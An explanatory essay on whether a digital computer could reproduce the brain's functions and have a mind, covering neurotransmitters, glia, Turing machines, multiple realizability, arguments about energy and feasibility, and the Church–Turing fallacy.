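# Substrate independence of mind: whether a digital computer could reproduce what the brain does, and what neurotransmitters and glia change

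## The claim, the argument for it, and the biology and computing it rests on

Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind depends on how a system works and how its parts fit together, not on what the parts are made of. If it is true, a brain has a mind because of what its cells do, and anything else that did the same things, such as a system of silicon chips, would have a mind too. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, called it a common assumption in the philosophy of mind, though "not entirely uncontroversial".

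The usual test case is a digital computer running a program that tracks every cell in someone's brain and every chemical signal between those cells, and calculates what each will do from one moment to the next. Would the program do what the brain does? If so, would it have a mind?

### Neurons, chemical signals and glia

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its short branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. That signal begins as a change in voltage. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 thousandths of a volt lower than outside, because pumps in the membrane push sodium ions (charged atoms) out and draw potassium ions in. When incoming signals raise the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. The voltage swings positive for about a millisecond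 before potassium flows out and brings it down. This swing is the action potential, or spike. Each patch of membrane triggers the next, so the spike travels the length of the axon without fading.

At the end of the axon, the signal usually changes from electrical to chemical. The junction with the next cell is called the synapse, and at most synapses a gap of about 20 millionths of a millimetre separates the two cells. The spike lets calcium into the tip of the axon, which causes small packets there to release neurotransmitters, the molecules a neuron uses to signal to another cell. The neurotransmitters drift across the gap and bind to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that fit them. Glutamate usually makes that cell more likely to fire a spike of its own, and GABA usually makes it less likely. A minority of neurons pass current directly to their neighbours through connecting pores.

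A neuromodulator is a signalling molecule that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often over a wide area and for seconds or longer. Dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline are familiar examples. The terms "transmitter" and "modulator" describe what a molecule does more than which molecule it is. Acetylcholine, for example, acts as a transmitter where nerve meets muscle and as a modulator in much of the brain.

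Glia are the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in a fatty sheath that speeds up the spike. Microglia are immune cells. Astrocytes touch both synapses and blood vessels, regulate the fluid around neurons, and clear away used transmitter. Neuroscientists still argue about how much astrocytes also take part in signalling.

The human brain has roughly one glial cell per neuron, though for decades the standard figures were 100 billion neurons and ten glia for each. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and found that the tissue evidence had always supported a ratio of roughly one to one, with estimates of 40 to 130 billion glia in total. A newer method, developed by Suzana Herculano-Houzel, supports this ratio. Researchers dissolve a brain into what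 BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* calls "brain soup", count the cell nuclei in small samples, and use a stain to identify the neurons. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells, as quoted in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Most of the other cells are presumably glia, though the method also counts cells from the capillaries, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

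The estimate of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Goriely (2024) calculated that, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A second group, led by Roberto Lent, had used the same method on five elderly women, and its data give 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure and stressed how hard it is to do this work on human brains. Whether the true number is 70 or 90 billion matters little to the debate about minds. The ratio of neurons to other cells matters more, because a program that simulated only the neurons would leave out about half the cells.

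### Turing machines and what they cannot compute

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device to define exactly what it means to calculate something by following rules. The device, now called a Turing machine, has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a finite number of internal states. At every step it reads one square. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes in the square, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit.

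The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes one that adds. It writes a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so that 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, with a single 0 between them. The machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1, and this is its whole program:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | B |
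| B | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| C | 1 | 1 | left | C |
| C | 0 | 0 | right | D |
| D | 1 | 0 | right | halt |

It erases the first 1, moves right until it reaches the gap, and fills the gap with a 1, leaving nine ones in a row. It then moves back to the left end, erases one more 1 and stops. Eight ones remain, which is how this notation writes 7. No step requires understanding what a number is.

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7. A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine can compute its output for every input. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that anything a person can calculate by following a finite set of rules is Turing-computable. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other by reading that machine's table from its own tape and following it. An ordinary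 computer is universal within the limits of its time and memory, so a new job requires different software but not different circuits.

But computers cannot compute every function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that one can list all possible Turing machines one after another, because each is a finite table. The functions on the whole numbers form a larger infinity that no such list can hold, so Turing machines can compute almost none of them.

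The best-known example is the halting problem: given a program and an input, determine whether the program will ever stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the short proof that no program can do this in every case. Suppose one could, and call it the checker. Build a new program, Q, that takes any program P as its input and uses the checker to find out whether P would halt when fed its own text. If the checker's answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Q stops at once. Now feed Q its own text. Q halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so there was no checker. (Textbooks usually credit this to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found that the problem is not in it; Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952 and Martin Davis the name in 1958, though Turing had proved a closely equivalent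 result.)

The proof shows that no single program can correctly determine whether every program halts, even with more speed or memory. Many programs, including the adding machine, obviously do halt, and a computer can confirm this by running them. The proof also gives a definite meaning to the idea that a brain might do something no computer could. Some process in the brain would have to produce the values of a function that no program can compute, such as the one that gives whether each program halts.

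### From brain processes to minds

The argument for substrate independence that most needs testing has five steps.

1. What a brain does results from physical processes in it.
2. A Turing machine can follow those processes as closely as the brain's functions require.
3. So a digital computer could in principle reproduce those functions.
4. A mind depends on nothing beyond those functions.
5. So mind is substrate independent.

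"Functions" here means the jobs a brain does, such as recognising a face, storing a memory or moving a hand, not mathematical functions, which pair inputs with outputs. Step 2 connects the two senses because it implies that every job the brain does depends only on Turing-computable functions.

Someone who believes that an immaterial soul steers the brain will reject step 1. For everyone else, the scientific case depends mainly on step 2, especially the words "as closely as the brain's functions require." A program can meet that standard without being a perfect copy, as long as its errors don't affect those functions. Showing that they don't takes neuroscience, because no theorem about Turing machines can establish it.

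Step 2 also does not require the brain to be a computer, a point on which many arguments go wrong. Programs model rivers and planetary systems, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not follow that rivers and planets compute anything. So the claim that brains do not run programs, even if true, is not an objection to step 2.

Step 4 is philosophical, and the argument relies on it more than its place in the list suggests. If it is true, then even without step 3, material matters only so far as it serves the functions. Step 3 adds a reason to think that something other than neurons could serve them. Without that reason, the thesis might be true but have no application, because living tissue might be the only material that can serve those functions.

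Turing gave an early version of the first three steps in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that a universal computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if real brains are "a sort of machine", a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. He acknowledged that this assumed the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, and noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics ruled that out. He also acknowledged that the computer would need enough storage and speed, and that nobody knew what program to write.

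Turing added that a computer can stand in for a machine that takes in data and prints out results, but not for a bulldozer. Brains also do some physical work. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes hormones that pass into the blood. A program could at most calculate how much hormone to release, and another device would have to release it. So step 3 concerns the control of the body and the processing behind it, with suitable hardware connecting the computer to the body.

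### Possible, feasible, sufficient

People who disagree about substrate independence are often answering different questions. One is whether a computer could in principle reproduce the brain's functions, given unlimited memory and time. Another is whether anyone could build and run a computer that does this. The third is whether that computer would have a mind or only imitate one.

An answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others. Some Turing-computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide, so even if a computer could reproduce the brain in principle, it might be impossible to build one that does. A failed attempt to simulate a brain, meanwhile, might show only that the computer was too small or the measurements too poor. Estimates of the computing power needed vary widely with the level of detail they assume. In 2003 Bostrom quoted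 one figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for a whole human brain, scaled up from a piece of the retina, and another of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He allowed that simulating the internal workings of synapses might require even more.

Even a perfect simulation of a brain would not settle whether the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as essential: outward behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect, the living organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. A program could match a brain on the first two levels and differ from it on the rest. Their illustrative assessments of current language models gave probabilities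 of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions used. The choice of which theories to trust affected the results as much as the interpretation of the evidence about the models, and the researchers warn against treating the spread as an established range.

### The chemical objection

Critics of substrate independence are right that brains are not networks of electrical switches. A switch in a chip is on or off, affects only the parts it is wired to, and works the same way from day to day. A synapse releases molecules in amounts that vary from one spike to the next, and some of them leak out of the gap and reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Modulators alter the effect of the next spike, astrocytes change how long a transmitter lingers, and hormones arrive from the rest of the body. A wiring diagram with a list of which neurons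 are firing leaves all of this out, so anyone who proposed to copy a mind from that information alone would have to explain why the omissions do not matter.

Turing (1950) already noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that in the nervous system "chemical phenomena are at least as important as electrical". He also granted that the nervous system is certainly not a machine that jumps between separate states. He thought the use of electricity in both brains and digital computers was a superficial similarity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have been a universal computer that ran on wheels and cards instead of electricity.

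A computer made of switches can also simulate things that are not switches, such as rain in a weather program. The concentration of dopamine at a synapse and the rate at which nearby cells clear it away are both quantities that a program can update. To refute step 2, a critic therefore has to show not just that chemistry matters, but that some chemical process in the brain cannot be computed by any program, or cannot be approximated closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. If the only difficulty is the number of molecules, the objection is about feasibility.

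The objection also applies to step 4, where it is harder to answer. Perhaps the chemistry matters in itself, and not just for what it gets neurons to do. Bostrom replied that transmitters and other small molecules affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computational activities, but this states the thesis without giving evidence for it. More usefully, he wrote that if experience cannot differ unless synaptic discharges also differ, a simulation needs no detail finer than the synapse. That condition is far from certain. Suppose a modulator could change how a pain feels while every discharge stayed the same. A program that copied only the discharges would miss the change, and although one that also tracked the modulator might capture it, the same dispute would then arise about the molecules.

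## What it means for a mind to be independent of its material

Four terms recur in arguments about whether a mind could exist in something other than a brain. They sound alike, and people often defend one and then assume the others without argument.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Substrate independence | The thesis that a mind depends on how a system is organised and works, not on what it is made of |
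| Multiple realizability | The thesis that one and the same mental state can occur in physically different systems |
| Medium independence | The property a process has if one can define it without reference to any particular physical material |
| Computational functionalism | The view that performing the right computation is sufficient for having a mind, consciousness included |

Medium independence differs from the other terms because it is a property of processes, including many mindless ones. Philosophers also extend "multiply realizable" to any job that different mechanisms can do, so we can try out both terms on things simpler than minds.

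### Sorting, corks, digestion and a spinning disc

A sorting program puts a list of names in alphabetical order. A laptop does this with voltages, and a clerk can follow the same steps with index cards, so sorting is multiply realizable. It is also medium independent, because the task can be defined without reference to any material.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Polger and Shapiro quote in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), uses corkscrews to distinguish multiple realizability from medium independence. Removing a cork is multiply realizable but not medium independent. One kind of corkscrew drills into the cork and pulls, while another slides two thin prongs down the sides, but both need a cork. For medium independence, Piccinini requires that even the inputs and outputs could be something else.

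Digestion allows even less variation in material. A glass flask with the right acid and enzymes can digest a meal, so digestion doesn't require a stomach, but it does require that chemistry. Piccinini defines digestion by "specific physical alterations of specific substances", in a passage that *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) quotes. A computer could simulate every reaction in a stomach without digesting any food.

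The analog integrator, a component of old mechanical computers, is harder to classify. A small wheel rests on a spinning disc, and the further it sits from the centre, the faster it turns. The operator moves the wheel in and out so that its distance from the centre equals a changing quantity *y*. When the disc turns through a small angle *dx*, a wheel of radius *r* turns through (*y*/*r*) *dx*, so its total rotation is (1/*r*)∫*y* *dx*, the integral of *y* multiplied by a constant.

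Chirimuuta notes in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that a rigid plastic disc would work as well as a metal one. But the philosopher Corey Maley denies that this sort of computing is medium independent, because the sizes, positions and rotations of the parts represent the numbers. Williams presents this as a counterexample to Piccinini in *Two senses of medium independence* (2025). Whether a process is medium independent depends partly on how we define it. An electronic circuit can also integrate, by accumulating charge, but only something rigid can integrate by turning a wheel. Brains raise the same problem, because we can define a process as "learning from a reward" or include the molecule and define it as "learning from a reward by releasing dopamine".

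Either claim about minds can also be true without the other. If humans and octopuses can feel the same pain, but nothing without living cells can feel anything, then multiple realizability is true and substrate independence is false. If only organisation matters, but no material except neurons can be organised in the right way, then substrate independence is true even though no mental state can occur in anything but neurons.

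Someone could also believe in substrate independence and reject computational functionalism, because they think a mind needs a certain physical pattern of cause and effect that a chip with artificial neurons would have but a program on an ordinary processor would not. Accepting computational functionalism and rejecting substrate independence is stranger but possible. If Maley is right about analog computing, the computation that suffices for a mind might be one that only certain materials can perform. Even if everything the brain computes were medium independent, consciousness might depend on something else the brain does.

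### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam brought multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in 1967. He was arguing against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state, for example, that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces his argument to two premises: some mental states can occur in physically different systems, and a state that can do so is not identical to any one of the physical states involved. It follows that some mental states are not identical to any one type of brain state.

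Putnam's evidence was that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. A defender of the brain-state theory would have to find a physical and chemical state that all these animals are in when, and only when, they feel pain. The theory covered every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it. It was also meant as a law of nature, so it would have to hold for any physically possible creature, including a silicon robot.

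Putnam proposed that mental states are machine states rather than brain states. He described these states with a table like a Turing machine's, but with signals from sense organs and commands to muscles in place of the tape, and with each row giving the probabilities of what happens next. On this hypothesis, being in pain is being in a particular state of a suitable table. The table is not specified in terms of neurons, and Putnam readily accepted that an immaterial soul could satisfy it too. He gave up the theory in 1988, partly because he had concluded that any physical system can count as running any such table if one is free to choose which physical states stand for which rows.

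David Lewis gave an early reply to the argument against the brain-state theory. He suggested that pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as temperature is the average energy of moving molecules in a gas and something else in a plasma. This preserves a modest version of the theory, but it doesn't undermine multiple realizability, since Lewis allows that pain occurs in both humans and molluscs.

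In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) question whether the supposed cases, including the octopus, really are the same state in different material. They require two systems to do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to the sameness, so that the systems are "differently the same". A red corkscrew and a blue one fail this test because colour plays no part in removing the cork.

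More serious candidates also fail. Experimenters rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, which looks like vision in different tissue, but they saw less well than normal ferrets, so the difference in the brain came with a difference in vision. Polger and Shapiro hold that human colour vision fails for the same reason, because the variation in the light-sensitive pigments in people's eyes only matches the variation in how people see colour.

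The more finely one describes the function, the stricter this test becomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realizability, but accepted them as one in the 2016 book. If mental states are described finely enough, no two people share one, and the test would then rule out multiple realizability for reasons unrelated to material. Other critics object that the test excludes too much ordinary biology. Living systems often maintain a function while the underlying mechanism changes, as when different circuits produce the same rhythm in crabs. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* argues that such cases are not scarce even by Polger and Shapiro's own standard.

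Evidence from animals may not be able to settle the matter. Octopuses and humans differ greatly in anatomy, but their cells use many of the same molecules. The protein CREB, for example, helps form long-term memories in flies, sea slugs and vertebrates. So even a perfect match between octopus pain and human pain would show only that brains with different layouts can produce the same pain. Polger and Shapiro reply to this sort of worry that the best evidence for what is possible would be many actual cases, and that these are missing. But silicon brains never had a chance to evolve on Earth, so we would expect to find none whether or not they are possible.

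### Does computing free the brain from its material?

Polger and Shapiro suspect that philosophers are confident that minds don't depend on a particular material because of the example of computers. The same word processor runs on many machines, so if thinking is computing, it should be able to run on different machines too. Piccinini has worked out the most detailed version of the idea that seems to justify this inference.

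On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to process "vehicles" according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical state that can vary, such as the voltage in a wire. The rule must respond only to certain differences between parts of the vehicle and ignore everything else about it. A calculator's circuits, for example, may respond to whether a voltage is near five volts or near zero, and not to the colour or weight of the wire. Piccinini thinks that neurons are similar. What matters about a train of spikes is their rate and timing, and a silicon circuit could produce spikes with the same rate and timing. (*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* contends that some neurotransmitters are vehicles too, which might tie part of the brain's computing to particular molecules.)

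Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that this definition is either too broad or too narrow. If we infer that a system is medium independent from what it responds to, then an ordinary door lock is a computer. Its input is the pattern of heights along a key, its output is open or shut, and it responds the same way whether the key is brass or steel, hot or cold. By similar reasoning, lawn sprinklers, bicycle gears and pistols are computers too. Piccinini himself says that an account of computation should not count things like these.

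Suppose instead that a system computes only if its rules are medium independent by definition, as a Turing machine's are. Laptops meet this condition because engineers build them to follow such rules. The brain cannot meet it, because nobody defined the brain's rules. Neuroscientists can discover what neurons respond to, but not a definition. This reading therefore excludes the brain, the case Piccinini most wanted to include. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a related tension: the account defines computation without regard to material but relies on biological purposes, which are sensitive to material.

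These are good objections to a definition of computing, but they weaken substrate independence less, because it does not require the brain to be a computer. A lock that responds only to the heights on a key will open with a key of any rigid material, provided the heights are right. Similarly, if what a brain does depends only on certain differences in its signals, another system with those differences could do the same.

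That "only" is hard to establish. Polger and Shapiro point out that "abstract" has two meanings here. A Turing machine is an abstract object, like the number seven, and has no material. A description can also be abstract because it leaves things out. Water does not become multiply realizable when somebody calls it "the stuff that fills the oceans", and neurons do not become medium independent when somebody describes them by their spike rates, because the chemistry left out of the description is still present in the brain.

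Williams draws the same distinction with an example from John Haugeland, who introduced the term "medium independence" to this debate. One could play a real game of chess with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops, but not billiards, because the size, weight and texture of the pieces are part of that game. Whether the brain is more like chess or billiards is a question for neuroscience and will not be settled by defining computation.

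### Thagard's energy argument

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, thinks philosophers have neglected something that every real brain and computer needs. His argument runs as follows:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material.
3. So information processing depends on material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

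The first premise is hard to dispute. A Turing machine needs no power supply because it is imaginary, but a real brain needs a constant supply of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses around 20% of its energy, and neurons die when their blood supply fails. To support the premise about material, Thagard observes that neurons run on glucose and chips on electricity, with different energy demands, speeds and limits.

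The argument fails at the step to its conclusion, at least as a refutation in principle. Thagard concedes that it is "not strictly deductive", because "depends on" may not carry over from one link to the next. The argument also shifts from "some material" to "a particular material". Its premises show that information processing needs some material that can supply and use energy, but substrate independence denies only that a mind needs a particular kind. If the argument worked, it would also show that sorting names depends on a particular material, since both premises are true of sorting. Yet the laptop, which runs on electricity, and the clerk, who runs on food, put the names in the same order while using very different amounts of energy.

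Thagard officially concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real-world cases. He has a point, particularly about speed. Recognising a predator is no use to an animal if it takes an hour. A neural network made of toilet paper, his example, would be too slow and fragile to do anything. If acting in time is part of what a mind does, many materials that could eventually carry out the right steps are unsuitable for making one.

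But this rules out toilet paper, not silicon. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the conventional computers of 2020, against about 20 watts for the brain. That is 25 million times as much. It is also the output of a nuclear power station, which is expensive but not imaginary. (A network that tracked the brain's chemistry as well would need more.)

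Thagard's main example of saving energy also weakens his argument. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of neurons, can do the same task as ordinary processors with far less power. Thagard explains that they do much of their work locally, run many units in parallel, and send signals only when there is something to send. These are all features of how the chips are organised, and most neuromorphic chips are still made of silicon, like ordinary processors.

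Using the energy argument to refute substrate independence in principle would require showing that a particular way of using energy is part of what makes something a mind. Some people believe something like this, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who ties consciousness to being alive, and John Searle, who credited it to the causal powers of brains. Thagard's premises support only the weaker conclusion that some materials won't work.

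### What could actually be built

Chirimuuta accepts that the interesting question is about feasibility, and gives it a definition. What a system does is practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system could feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to be able to do.

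Living cells and inorganic materials, for example, are "fundamentally different." "Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of the resources people have, without relying on imaginary technology. Chirimuuta counts only the brain's cognitive abilities, so a copy would not have to maintain cell membranes.

This separates cases that the older term groups together. Microsoft Word is medium independent in principle, but nobody could build a Babbage engine big and fast enough to run it. The integrator passes because its disc can be made of plastic. Current artificial neural networks meet the feasibility condition but not the richness condition, because they leave out the brain's chemical signalling and reproduce only some of its abilities. A description that included every relevant molecule might be rich enough, but Chirimuuta thinks a computer would need impossible resources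 to run it for a whole brain.

This rests on an argument about evolution. A forearm used for signalling carries one bit per position if only "up" and "down" count. If every angle an observer can tell apart counts, it carries much more, though errors become more likely. The richer code is efficient because it uses the peculiarities of arms, which also makes it harder to transfer to a flag or a candle. Digital computers are deliberately built the less efficient way. Their code uses few of their physical properties, and they spend extra energy, on fans for instance, to stop the rest from interfering. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy. Chirimuuta therefore argues that they will have evolved to use whatever properties their cells have, and that no description that leaves out most of those properties will capture what the brain does.

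The philosopher Zoe Drayson has replied that earlier arguments of this kind confuse a computation with its implementation. The properties of neurons affect how a brain computes, she argues, but the computation itself is a formal system that isn't tied to any material. Chirimuuta responds by asking why anyone should think the brain implements a formal system at all. Computers do so because engineers built them to, whereas the brain evolved without any such design. Even if the brain did implement a formal system, this would have little practical significance if the only alternative hardware were a data centre the size of Asia.

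The evolutionary argument makes it likely that brains use more of their physics than computers do, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they use so much of it that no feasible substitute exists. A brain has to keep working despite fevers, noise and the constant replacement of its molecules, so it cannot let every physical detail affect what it does. Chirimuuta allows for noise control but treats it as a minor limit. Chirimuuta also cites some contrary evidence, in which a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. A different material might also have useful peculiarities of its own, and a copy would not have to work as efficiently as the brain to do what the brain does.

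Chirimuuta nevertheless concludes that approximating the brain's workings on digital hardware is not a feasible way to produce human-like general intelligence, including consciousness and understanding. The argument does not rule out that artificial networks have some alien intelligence of their own. The conclusion depends on how much computing it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in a neural circuit, which the paper does not calculate. Chirimuuta suggests this calculation as future work because it would show whether the obstacle is closer to today's energy supply or to a cosmic limit. If it is today's energy supply, better hardware could remove it.

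## Whether the Church–Turing thesis shows that a computer can do what a brain does

Chirimuuta's objection concerns what anyone could build. Mathematics does not show that a computer could do whatever a brain does even in principle, though many philosophers and computer scientists have thought it settled that question decades ago. They reason that a Turing machine can do whatever any mechanism can do, and the brain is a mechanism, so a Turing machine can do whatever a brain does. There is a similar but better argument.

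### A brain made of logic

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, gave the first theory of mind and brain to use Turing's notion of computation. Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist who had been looking for the logic of the nervous system since the 1920s. Walter Pitts was about twenty and had learned logic partly by attending university classes without enrolling. They made five assumptions:

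1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same moment, whatever it was doing before.
3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop a neuron from firing.
5. The structure of the network never changes.

On these assumptions, all the neurons in the network update at the same time, and "and", "or" and "not" are enough to describe how they affect one another. If a neuron needs two active synapses to fire, and two other neurons have one synapse each on it, it fires only when both of them fired a step earlier ("and"). If they have two synapses each, it fires when either of them did ("or"). If the second neuron's two synapses are then replaced with an inhibitory one, the receiving neuron fires when the first neuron fired and the second did not ("not").

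McCulloch and Pitts used these parts to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, though one that stays there feels cold. Let *H* and *C* be the skin's receptors for heat and cold, and let two further neurons, *Hot* and *Cold*, produce the sensations. The network has to obey two rules:

- *Hot* fires at step *t* if and only if *H* fired at *t* − 1, or *C* fired at *t* − 3 but not at *t* − 2.
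- *Cold* fires at step *t* if and only if *C* fired at both *t* − 2 and *t* − 1.

A brief touch makes *C* fire once, which sets off *Hot*. A longer touch makes it fire twice, which sets off *Cold*. A handful of neurons can do this. McCulloch and Pitts proposed only that such a circuit would produce the illusion, not that the nervous system contains this particular one. The mathematician John von Neumann later used their technique to describe the design of digital computers, and engineers still build circuits from such parts, called logic gates.

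Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts briefly discuss Turing machines. They write that a network with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, and that without the tape it can compute only some of those things. Readers have often taken this as a proof that networks of neurons can compute anything a Turing machine can. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that this is wrong, because McCulloch and Pitts expected the networks to be weaker without a tape and proved nothing on the subject, writing only that the results were "easily shown". Stephen Kleene, who found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of networks with loops obscure, started again and proved that the networks are equivalent to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape.

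The tape matters because a network of *k* neurons has only 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible patterns of firing. If the network has to check whether a row of ones is followed by an equally long row of zeros, a long enough row will leave it with too few patterns to keep count. A Turing machine can check rows of any length by repeatedly crossing off a single one and a single zero on its tape, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same.

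The weakness of these networks does not affect the argument about minds. Step 2 requires a Turing machine to be able to simulate the brain, not the other way round. A Turing machine can simulate any McCulloch–Pitts network, so step 2 would be proved if brains were such networks.

But they are not, as McCulloch and Pitts knew. Real connections change with learning, for example. They showed that for any network with changeable synapses there is a fixed one, with extra loops, that behaves the same way, but warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought that temporary changes in a real neuron's responsiveness come from continuous changes in its threshold, which depend on electrical and chemical conditions. McCulloch also explained in a letter, which Piccinini quotes, that the theory left out the irregularities caused by chemical changes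 because those irregularities belonged to "a theory of error" and not to a theory of knowledge. Treating chemical effects as errors might be fair for poisoning, but it is a poor way to treat dopamine, which affects how a healthy brain learns.

### What the thesis covers

According to the Church–Turing thesis, whatever can be calculated by an effective method is Turing-computable. An effective method is a finite number of exact instructions that a clerk could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The thesis does not depend on any theory of neurons. In 1936, a "computer" was a person who did the clerk's job. Copeland stresses in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing meant his machine as an idealised model of this clerk, and that he wanted to find out which problems no clerk could solve.

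Nobody can prove the thesis as one proves a theorem, because it connects an informal idea to a precise one, but the evidence for it is very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four kinds of evidence. One is that nobody has found a counterexample. Another is that a Turing machine seems able to copy anything a clerk does while following instructions. A third is that several logicians in the 1930s tried to define calculation by rules in very different ways, and all their definitions turned out to pick out the same functions.

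The fourth kind of evidence is that an obvious way to construct a counterexample fails. We can list all the Turing machines and define a function whose value for each number *n* differs from whatever the *n*th machine produces when given *n*. No machine on the list computes this function, but the definition doesn't give a clerk an effective method for computing it either. Some machines never produce anything, and the clerk would have to solve the halting problem to know which ones.

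All this evidence is about people following rules. The thesis applies to the result when a person does long division, for example. But that person's brain is also regulating sleep, noticing smells and getting bored, and nothing in the work of Church or Turing implies that those processes amount to carrying out instructions.

The thesis is easy to misread because logicians use "mechanical" to mean "effective", and neither word has its everyday meaning in logic, as Copeland warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). "A Turing machine can do anything mechanical" sounds like a claim about machines, but it is about what a human clerk can do. Copeland also observes that this usage makes it hard to ask whether a machine could do something no clerk could, because the question becomes whether some mechanical procedures are not mechanical.

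### The Church–Turing fallacy

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, takes the term "Church–Turing fallacy" from Copeland. People commit this fallacy when they infer, from the Church–Turing thesis and the assumption that the brain is a mechanism, that the brain computes or at least that a Turing machine can simulate it. The thesis applies to functions that someone can calculate by following rules, so they must first show that the brain's functions are of that kind.

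Von Neumann may have been the first to make the mistake. In 1951 he wrote that a suitable finite network can do "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". Piccinini finds the wording hard to interpret. Von Neumann might have meant that if neural activity is computation, a Turing machine or a McCulloch–Pitts network, perhaps with a tape, can compute the same thing. That is sound, but it assumes that neural activity is computation. If he meant what the words seem to mean, the claim is false. The instruction "Give 1 if the program halts on this input and 0 if it does not" is complete and unambiguous, but no finite network can carry it out for every program and input.

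Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". They presented this as a consequence of Turing's results, but those results imply that it is false. The halting function is a counterexample here too, since a definite rule pairs each input with an output.

Perhaps no brain does anything like solving the halting problem, in which case the counterexample is irrelevant. But supporting that claim takes evidence about brains, and the fallacy is to think that logic has already supplied it.

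Critics of artificial intelligence have misread the Church–Turing thesis in the same way as advocates have. Searle denies that running a program is enough for a mind, but he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain, because he took "Church's thesis" to mean that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. Copeland objects that a precise mathematical description of the brain might involve uncomputable mathematics, and that Searle overlooked this possibility.

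In a more interesting argument from 1978, Daniel Dennett said that a theory of intelligence explains nothing if it assumes a smaller intelligent agent inside the head. He argued that the most basic parts in the theory must therefore do only what "any fool can do", which, by the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can also do. It would follow that any psychology that explains intelligence without assuming it describes something a Turing machine could do.

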